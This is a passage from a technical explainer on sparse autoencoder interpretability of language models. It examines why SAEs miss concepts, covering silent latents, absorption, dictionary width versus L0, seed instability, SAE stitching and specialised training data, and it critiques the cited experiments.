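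If a probe detects the concept in the activation but the latent never appears, the dictionary may lack a suitable direction, or another latent may have absorbed the concept. For example, once the decoder direction for "short" includes "starts with S", the best code for the word needs only the "short" latent, so even a perfect search leaves the general "starts with S" latent silent. The reconstruction error can help distinguish the two cases, because an absorbed concept is still present in the reconstruction.

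Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind tried this kind of search on language models in 2024 and called it inference-time optimisation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant called gradient pursuit, which adds latents one at a time and readjusts the values of those already chosen after each addition. The method also let researchers test one decoder at many levels of sparsity without retraining.

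In the team's tests on a one-layer model, the search preserved more of the model's performance than the original encoders did at the same sparsity. A dictionary trained with about 99 active latents per input also beat dictionaries trained with fewer, even when the search used only a few latents. Some concepts that a very sparse SAE seems to lack may therefore be easier to find by training an SAE with more active latents and then using the search to select only a few for each input.

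These results provide limited evidence about silent latents. For one latent that the team examined closely, the encoder and the search gave similar values when the latent was strongly active, but the two barely correlated at low values, where threshold suppression occurs. The researchers couldn't tell whether the weak values were mostly noise or whether the two methods were detecting real but faint signals differently. They saw no obvious difference in interpretability among the few latents they inspected by hand, but left open whether the search's codes are as interpretable as the encoder's.

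The test that replaced the encoder with FISTA avoided this uncertainty by using artificial data with known concepts. On a language model, labelled texts are needed to check whether the search adds the right latents.

### Why better encoders don't settle the question

Changing the encoder can improve reconstruction without activating any silent latents. Yin and colleagues later replaced the fixed sparsity rule of trained SAEs with a learned function, the ratio of two polynomials. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an SAE with such a function can reconstruct activations better than one with JumpReLU. In the proof, each input activates the same latents as it does with JumpReLU, and the improvement comes only from adjusting their values.

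The team also fine-tuned the encoder and decoder, so the experiments changed more than the sparsity rule. On Pythia-160m, the squared error of one ReLU SAE fell from 0.0260 to 0.0169 at almost the same L0. The same fine-tuning with the new activation function frozen at its starting shape reduced the error only to 0.0254, so most of the gain came from learning the shape. The learned function had a jump near zero, much like JumpReLU, which suggests that it mainly corrected shrinkage.

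Upgrading a ReLU SAE on the same model barely changed the accuracy of probes that could use every latent (93.69% before and 93.71% after, on eight classification tasks). The probes had little room to improve, but the result gives no sign that the upgrade recovered missing concepts.

Training a stronger encoder together with the decoder can also change the dictionary. In one artificial experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, SAEs whose encoders had a hidden layer learned dictionaries that scored about 10% higher on similarity to the true directions. Such a comparison can't show whether the ordinary SAE had the right latents but didn't activate them.

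The same applies to BeFOND, a method by Vafaii and colleagues that replaces the encoder with repeated updates to the code, in which each active latent lowers the readings of others that overlap with it. On Gemma 2 2B, with 524,288 latents, a classifier restricted to one BeFOND latent reached an average accuracy of 78.9% across the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues compiled. The best one-pass SAE with the same training data reached 77.4%. But another iterative method, which learned its decoder with a standard optimiser, reached only 75.1%, so repeated inference alone doesn't guarantee better latents. Vafaii and colleagues also describe earlier results with iterative methods on language models as mixed. Running BeFOND's inference on an ordinary SAE's dictionary would test more directly whether that SAE's encoder misses concepts.

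### The latents that "yellow" removes

In the "yellow shovel" experiment, a large pre-activation test on real SAEs, Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a bare noun and adding up to five adjectives. They compared which latents were active on the noun in each phrase. Usually, 20% to 60% of the latents active on the bare noun were no longer active after adjectives were added. This share doesn't include new latents, such as those for "yellow".

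The first adjective usually caused the largest loss of the noun's latents. Going from one adjective to five raised the share lost by roughly 20 percentage points. Losses also grew with depth, with a single adjective removing about half of the noun's latents in later layers. The pattern was similar across GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

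Losses on this scale can be avoided when concepts are nearly perpendicular directions that add together. Using artificial data of this kind, the team compared the latents active for each concept alone with those active when both concepts were present. Wide enough SAEs kept most of the expected latents, but narrow ones often lost some, perhaps because their latents mixed several concepts. Limited width can therefore also cause a latent to fall silent.

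When the researchers applied the same SAE to earlier layers, 50% to 80% of the latents lost in the middle layers of the Gemma models and GPT-2 Small had been active there. The share was about 40% in Llama and 80% in Mistral, where only a few layers had SAEs. In most Gemma SAEs, this earlier activity was usually on the noun itself. This fits the idea that the model had already used the information. However, the SAE had learned its directions and thresholds from a different layer, so a latent that fired in an earlier layer may not have represented the same concept there.

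Bolik and colleagues then looked at the pre-activations of the lost latents that had been active earlier. On Gemma 3 270M, around 80% were near zero on the noun, but the results were very different on two other models. The sparsity rules may explain much of the difference, because they allow different pre-activations for a silent latent.

| SAE | Possible pre-activations of a silent latent | Lost latents on the noun |
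|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, Gemma 3 270M | Anything up to the latent's threshold | About 80% near zero |
| ReLU, Mistral 7B | Zero or below | Almost all clearly negative |
| TopK, GPT-2 Small | Any value, if k others are larger | Few near zero, few clearly negative |

In a ReLU SAE, the encoder bias acts as a threshold, so a silent latent's pre-activation can be clearly negative even when the activation points towards the concept. The negative values in Mistral therefore don't necessarily mean that the model removed these latents more strongly, which is how Bolik and colleagues interpret them. In GPT-2, a latent that is silent because other latents outranked it can have a pre-activation well above 0.1, the upper limit of the near-zero band. Such a latent belongs to neither group, which may be why both groups were small.

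For the JumpReLU SAEs, "near zero" means between minus the threshold and plus the threshold, which includes every silent latent whose pre-activation isn't strongly negative. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.59, the pre-activation would fall in this band 73% of the time for a concept of strength 0.5, and more than 99.9% of the time for interference alone, with no concept present. Full absorption also lowers the pre-activation to the level of an absent concept. A rate of 80% is therefore compatible with a faint signal, no signal or absorption, and it doesn't establish that the latents were removed rather than held below their thresholds.

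The paper gives near-zero rates only for lost latents, but a control could separate some of these explanations. For each lost latent, one could compare its pre-activation on "yellow shovel" with its pre-activation on phrases such as "yellow curtain", where the noun alone doesn't activate it. A higher value on "yellow shovel" would mean that part of the signal remains below the threshold. Equal values would suggest that the signal has gone from this position or that another latent has absorbed it. It would also help to know how far each latent exceeded its threshold on the bare noun, since a drop from just above to just below needs much less explanation than a drop from three times the threshold to zero.

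Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption explains most of the losses. Their Gemma SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, yet the losses followed broadly the same trends as in the other SAE designs. This evidence is weak because the language models also differed and Matryoshka training doesn't eliminate absorption. A more direct check would be to look for a newly active latent whose decoder direction contains part of the lost latent's direction.

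To test interference, they also added random decoder directions from the SAE to the bare noun's activation, rescaled the added vector to the length of the original activation, and counted how many of the noun's latents went silent. In the Gemma models, additions with only positive weights caused losses as large as those from real adjectives in some layers. But these losses were concentrated in early and middle layers, whereas losses from real adjectives grew with depth. In the other three models, random additions caused heavy losses whether the weights were positive, negative or mixed, although losses from real adjectives were similar across all models. The researchers conclude that interference may contribute but doesn't explain the whole pattern.

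Adding random directions, however, imitates the effect of an adjective poorly. The team's comparison across layers added 1,500 directions at once, with positive weights between 0 and 10. If the average of all decoder directions had a length of 0.1, it would contribute more than three times as much to the sum as the directions' differences from it. The test may therefore mostly measure the effect of pushing the activation along a single common direction. A closer imitation would be to take the change that "yellow" makes to the activation of other nouns, add it to the activation of "shovel", and count how many of the shovel's latents go silent.

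## Retraining with a different width, sparsity or dataset

Tests on a trained SAE can reveal a latent that the sparsity rule keeps silent. But if they find no latent for a concept, they don't show whether more latents, a looser sparsity setting or different training text would have produced one. Researchers have to retrain the SAE to find out.

### Changing width and L0 separately

The most informative experiment trains SAEs at two widths and two L0 levels on the same activations, and repeats each of the four combinations with several random seeds. The researcher then measures recall for the concept in every SAE. If only one explanation applied at a time, the results would look like this:

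| Why the original SAE misses the concept | More latents, same L0 | Same width, higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| The sparsity rule silences its latent | Still silent | Latent fires |
| The dictionary has too few latents | Gets a latent | Still missing |
| Sparsity kept it out of the dictionary | Still missing | Gets a latent |
| A more specific latent absorbed it | Silent, perhaps on more inputs | Fires on more inputs |

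Retraining with a higher L0 should help both when the original SAE had a latent for the feature but it stayed silent, and when sparsity kept the feature out of the dictionary. Searching the original SAE's decoder directions for the feature can distinguish these cases.

Changing one setting at a time isn't enough. In the five-concept example, C is common but faint and E is strong but rare. The table lists which concepts get a latent at each combination of width and L0 penalty.

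| | λ = 1.5 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three latents | A, B, D | A, B, D |
| Four latents | A, B, D, E | A, B, D, C |

Adding a latent and lowering the penalty together recovers feature C in a model that starts with three latents and a penalty of 1.5, but neither change is enough alone. Someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither width nor sparsity was the problem. Adding a latent is enough to recover feature E, but only if the penalty stays high.

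It's hard to change width without also changing sparsity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of eight widths on GPT-2 Small with the same sparsity penalty, but L0 still rose from 35 with 768 latents to 44 with 12,288. If a concept has a latent only in the wider SAE, either change could be the cause.

TopK holds L0 fixed as width increases, so new latents compete with old ones to be among the k that activate. Suppose k is 2 and an input contains concepts B, C and E. An SAE without a latent for E activates the latents for B and C. A wider SAE that has a latent for E activates the latents for B and E instead, and the latent for C goes silent.

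A wider SAE may also split a concept that a narrower one represents with a single latent. Leask and colleagues give the example of three shapes in three colours. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two per input. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", and activate only one. The small SAE's "blue" latent has perfect recall, but the best single latent in the larger SAE has only 33%, because each of its three blue latents fires on a third of the blue shapes. The larger SAE still distinguishes every colour, so the crossed experiment needs to measure recall for groups of latents too.

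To test whether real latents are combinations of this kind, the team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It reconstructed a latent for Albert Einstein from parts that included ones for scientists, famous people and words starting with a capital E. With about four parts per latent, it explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so many latents seem to be partly combinations.

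Changing L0 also changes the directions the SAE learns. *Sparse but Wrong* showed that setting L0 too low can mix concepts in those directions. A latent that appears at a higher L0 may therefore be a cleaner version of one that already existed at the lower L0.

### What changes with the seed alone

A latent can also appear or disappear because training started from different random weights. Suppose a concept gets a latent in half of all training runs, whatever the width. If a researcher trains an SAE that lacks this latent and then trains a wider one, the latent will appear half the time even though width has no effect. With five seeds at each width, the chance of finding it in all of the wide SAEs and none of the narrow ones is about 0.1%.

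Estimates of the seed effect vary widely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues compared, 94% of latents had a counterpart in another SAE of the same width with a cosine similarity above 0.7. That test is easier to pass because several latents could share one counterpart.

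*Position* matched latents one to one between TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and found an average similarity of 0.80. About one pair in six had a similarity below 0.58. These differences affect what the latents represent. A language model rated how similar in meaning the automatic descriptions of matched latents were. Pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

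The results conflict on which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK depended more on the seed than ReLU did, even at similar sparsity, whereas *Position* found TopK among the most consistent designs. *Position* used a smaller model and dictionary, and chose the settings for each design that gave the most consistent results, so its figures show how consistent each design can be when tuned for consistency.

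Rare latents were the least stable:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity to the match in another run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The concepts that extra width is most likely to restore are therefore also most likely to appear with some training seeds and not others. Overall performance scores don't measure this, since two SAEs can perform similarly and contain different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that functional behavior doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

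*Position* also found instability in dictionaries with more latents than concepts, so instability alone doesn't show that a dictionary is too narrow. In artificial data with 80 concepts, SAEs with 160 latents matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. Several learned directions could represent the same concept about equally well, and different runs learned different ones. With 80 latents for 800 concepts, the two figures were 0.75 and 0.60, but the 0.75 covers only the 80 concepts paired with a latent and excludes the other 720.

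A latent that disappears in a new run may also have been replaced by several others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. Unstable latents had little individual effect on reconstruction or the model's predictions, and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Using artificial data, the researchers showed that SAEs could recover the same small subspace in every run but divide it among different latents. Comparing only single latents between runs would make a concept represented by that subspace look lost.

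### London boroughs and chemical elements

In the best-known comparison of widths, from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. All three SAEs had the same L1 penalty and averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the largest SAE, the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They take this as a sign that the model represents many more concepts than the SAE captured, and that even larger SAEs might recover them.

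The search can't distinguish a missing latent from a weak or silent one. For each concept, the team gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model then wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of any description. A borough's latent would count as missing if the L1 penalty had silenced it or if it fell outside the top five. A combination of other latents could also identify the borough. According to the paper, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City.

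A second analysis provides stronger evidence that width matters. The researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and estimated how often each name occurred in text like the SAE's training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and larger SAEs had latents for rarer ones. In every SAE, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was slightly below

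1 / (number of live latents)

This frequency is about once in a million tokens for the smallest SAE and about once in 12 million for the largest, which had about 12 million live latents. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of live latents made the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincide. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

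The frequency-times-squared-strength rule predicts roughly this if concepts have similar strengths and their frequencies follow Zipf's law, meaning the N-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/N. Templeton and colleagues suggest the connection to Zipf's law but call it speculative.

*Position* found an even stronger bias toward common concepts in an experiment on artificial data, with ten groups of 80 concepts and a dictionary of only 80 latents. The number of latents for each group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4. By that rule, the most common group gets about 38 latents, and a group one-tenth as common gets one or two.

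However, a shortage of latents can't fully explain the missing boroughs. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE (some 22 million) were dead, so the dictionary had plenty of unused room. A better training method might have produced latents for the boroughs without any extra width.

Besides affecting the competition for latents, rarity may make Claude represent an element more faintly, which would make the L1 penalty more likely to remove it. The SAEs were trained on text very similar to Claude's training text, so a name that is rare in one is rare in the other. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, since it was the same for all three SAEs and the wider ones found rarer concepts. But the study doesn't report several seeds at each width or compare penalties, so it can't show how many of the missing concepts a higher L0 would have restored.

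Only some of the extra latents represented new concepts. A group of latents about earthquakes appeared in the two larger SAEs with no nearby equivalent in the smallest. But the smallest SAE's single "San Francisco" latent became two in the middle SAE and eleven in the largest.

### Moving latents from one SAE to another

To separate new concepts from finer versions of old ones, Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching. They take one latent from a larger SAE, add its contribution to the smaller SAE's reconstruction, and check whether the squared error falls. Suppose the smaller SAE's error on an input is e, and the new latent has the value f and a decoder direction d of length 1. Adding the latent changes the squared error by

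‖e − fd‖² − ‖e‖² = f² − 2f(e·d)

If the smaller SAE missed the concept completely, e·d equals f and the squared error falls by f². If it already reconstructed the concept, e·d is zero and the error rises by f², because the sum now contains the concept twice. The error falls only if more than half of the new latent's contribution was missing from the smaller SAE's reconstruction.

A silenced latent in the smaller SAE would leave the same error, so the decoder directions matter too. The researchers call a latent "novel" if its direction has a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. They call the others "reconstruction latents". Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the same work, give the results of adding each latent from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768:

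| Type of latent | Lowers the error | Raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

About 43% of the larger SAE's latents were novel by this definition (the post's summary gives 35%, which doesn't match its own counts), and 96% of those lowered the error. Only about 6% of latents lacked a close counterpart in another SAE of the same width, so a change of seed would explain only a small part of the difference.

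One novel latent in the larger SAE responds to "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE has a similarity of only 0.35 and responds to words such as "suggest" and "note". On text where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. The extra error and the lack of a close match both suggest that the smaller SAE lacks a latent for this phrase.

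The 281 reconstruction latents that lowered the error are more ambiguous. For each one, the smaller SAE already had a latent with a similar direction, but its reconstruction still lacked part of what the new latent supplied. The existing latent may have been silent on some of those inputs, or the L1 penalty may have shrunk its value. A similarity just above 0.7 could also mean that the two latents represent related but different concepts. Checking the smaller SAE's pre-activations on these inputs would help distinguish suppression from the other explanations.

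Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's squared error by almost 10%, about half the improvement from training at the larger width. But adding them also raised L0 from 35 to 53, compared with 40 for the larger SAE. A lower sparsity penalty at the original width would have reduced the error too, so the 10% isn't due only to width.

The other half of the method swaps groups of similar latents, such as replacing one latent in the smaller SAE with the two it split into. A swap usually raised the error a little but nearly always lowered L0, which is expected if finer latents mainly reduce the sparsity penalty. The researchers could move gradually from one SAE to the next by adding the novel latents and then making these swaps.

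The cut-off of 0.7 was a judgment based on GPT-2. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, added latents stopped helping at a similarity closer to 0.4. The same similarity can therefore indicate an old concept in one pair of SAEs and a new one in another.

Leask and colleagues also tested the best single latent for each of eight classification tasks in SAEs with widths from 768 to 98,304. Extra width did not consistently help, and the pattern differed between tasks. New latents in a wider SAE can reduce the overall error without providing a better detector for any particular concept.

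### Using the same width on narrower data

If a dictionary has too few latents to cover everything in general text, training it on a narrower subject should leave more latents for that subject. In the five-concept example, if E were ten times as common in the training data, the fourth latent would represent E instead of C.

*Decoding Dark Matter* tested this idea with a general SAE that had 16,384 latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2B. Starting from about 9,000 tokens of physics papers, the researchers retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related web text and fine-tuned the SAE on them. For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy on the full web dataset. They counted a word as represented if it was among the ten words that some latent's decoder direction promoted most, which measures what the dictionary contains regardless of whether the latents fire. At an L0 of 100, the specialised SAE represented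 a larger share of the rare words in physics papers than the comparison SAE did.

Another experiment in the paper varied both width and data. It used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. The researchers used SAEs to find the latents carrying information about gender, switched them off, and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. They also made a narrow SAE by keeping only 4,096 of the 32,768 latents. The table shows the accuracy for the group on which the classifier did worst.

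| SAE | Full width | One eighth of the width |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 48.6% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 78.8% |

Specialised training raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points at full width and by 30.2 points when latents were scarce, which fits a capacity explanation. But the narrow general SAE had lost seven eighths of its latents and received no further training. Fine-tuning it on almost any text might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, so the narrower data probably accounts for less than the full 30.2 points.

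O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU SAEs from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer of the same Gemma 2 models. Across L0 levels, the medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance in the activations, and the language model performed better when it used their reconstructions. The medical SAEs had latents for topics such as infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, whereas the examples from a Gemma Scope SAE included latents for "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

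The medical SAEs also left less error that linear regression could predict from the activation. Engels and colleagues attribute much of that error to concepts without a latent, so this result supports the idea that the medical SAEs had latents for more of the concepts in the text. The medical SAE paper describes the rest of the error as both higher and lower than in Gemma Scope, so it doesn't show whether the encoders also made fewer mistakes.

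These comparisons have some weaknesses. When the team scored interpretability, they compared medical SAEs with 65,000 latents against Gemma Scope SAEs with 32,000, and they didn't measure recall for individual medical concepts. For Gemma 2 9B, they raised the target L0 from 20 to about 650 as they increased the width, so their own SAEs don't isolate the effect of width. The medical questions also share a uniform format, which gives an SAE trained on that format an advantage in reconstructing it.

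A general SAE may fail to learn a concept because it saw too few examples, however wide its dictionary. Retraining on narrower data can then improve results even if latents weren't scarce. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on general text had no latents for a chatbot's refusals, while SAEs trained on chat data did. General text contains few such refusals, so adding latents without adding examples might not have helped.

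Narrower data can also lower the threshold of an existing latent. In the earlier JumpReLU example with an L0 penalty of 1.5, three quarters of the borderline inputs contained the concept, and the threshold settled at 1.73. If the concept becomes three times as common and the interference stays the same, nine in ten borderline inputs contain it, and the threshold falls to about 1.37. Signals between the two thresholds would then activate the latent, even though the dictionary's capacity has not increased. Checking whether the original SAE already had a matching decoder direction helps distinguish this effect from a gain in capacity.

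Another test is to compare the two SAEs on general text. If the specialised SAE gained medical latents by replacing others, it should represent some common concepts worse than the original does. If it represents them all equally well, the original SAE probably had unused latents or too few medical examples.

*Decoding Dark Matter* tried another approach that keeps the text the same and changes how much each example counts. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a batch of N examples. The researchers instead minimised

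(1/t) · log[(1/N) · Σ exp(t · Lᵢ)]

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. When t is large, the result is close to the loss on the worst example. Frequency then matters much less, because a rare concept that causes a large error determines the loss whenever it appears. In the five-concept example with four latents and no sparsity penalty, minimising the worst error would leave out C, the faintest concept, instead of E.

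On a small model trained on children's stories, SAEs with 64 latents trained with this loss had lower error on rare words but slightly higher average error. Both kinds of SAE used the same text, so a lack of examples can't explain the difference. This favors the view that SAEs leave out rare concepts because those concepts contribute little to the average loss. But the test measured error on words, so it doesn't show that individual rare concepts gained latents.

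### Sweeps that vary both settings

He et al. trained SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, each at target L0s of 80 and 160. This covers all four combinations in the crossed design, but they report only reconstruction and the effect on the language model. For the outputs of attention layers, the wider SAEs recovered the model's performance less reliably than the narrower ones at the same L0. They suggest this is because the larger dictionary splits concepts into less consistent pieces and absorbs general concepts. Measuring recall for named concepts could test this explanation.

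Other studies used named concepts, but none reports recall for individual concepts at each combination of width and L0 with several seeds. Templeton et al. varied the width at a single L1 penalty. Kantamneni et al. compared SAEs of different widths and L0 levels, but their main results come from probes that combine many latents. Chanin et al. examined both width and L0 for first-letter concepts, but absorption makes the effect of width hard to interpret there.

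With public collections of SAEs, such a study could take much less compute. He et al. list several, including Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope. If a collection includes two widths at the same two L0 levels, researchers can run the comparison on labelled text without training anything. But with only one seed per setting, they couldn't tell whether a concept missing from one SAE would still be missing if that SAE were retrained with a different seed.
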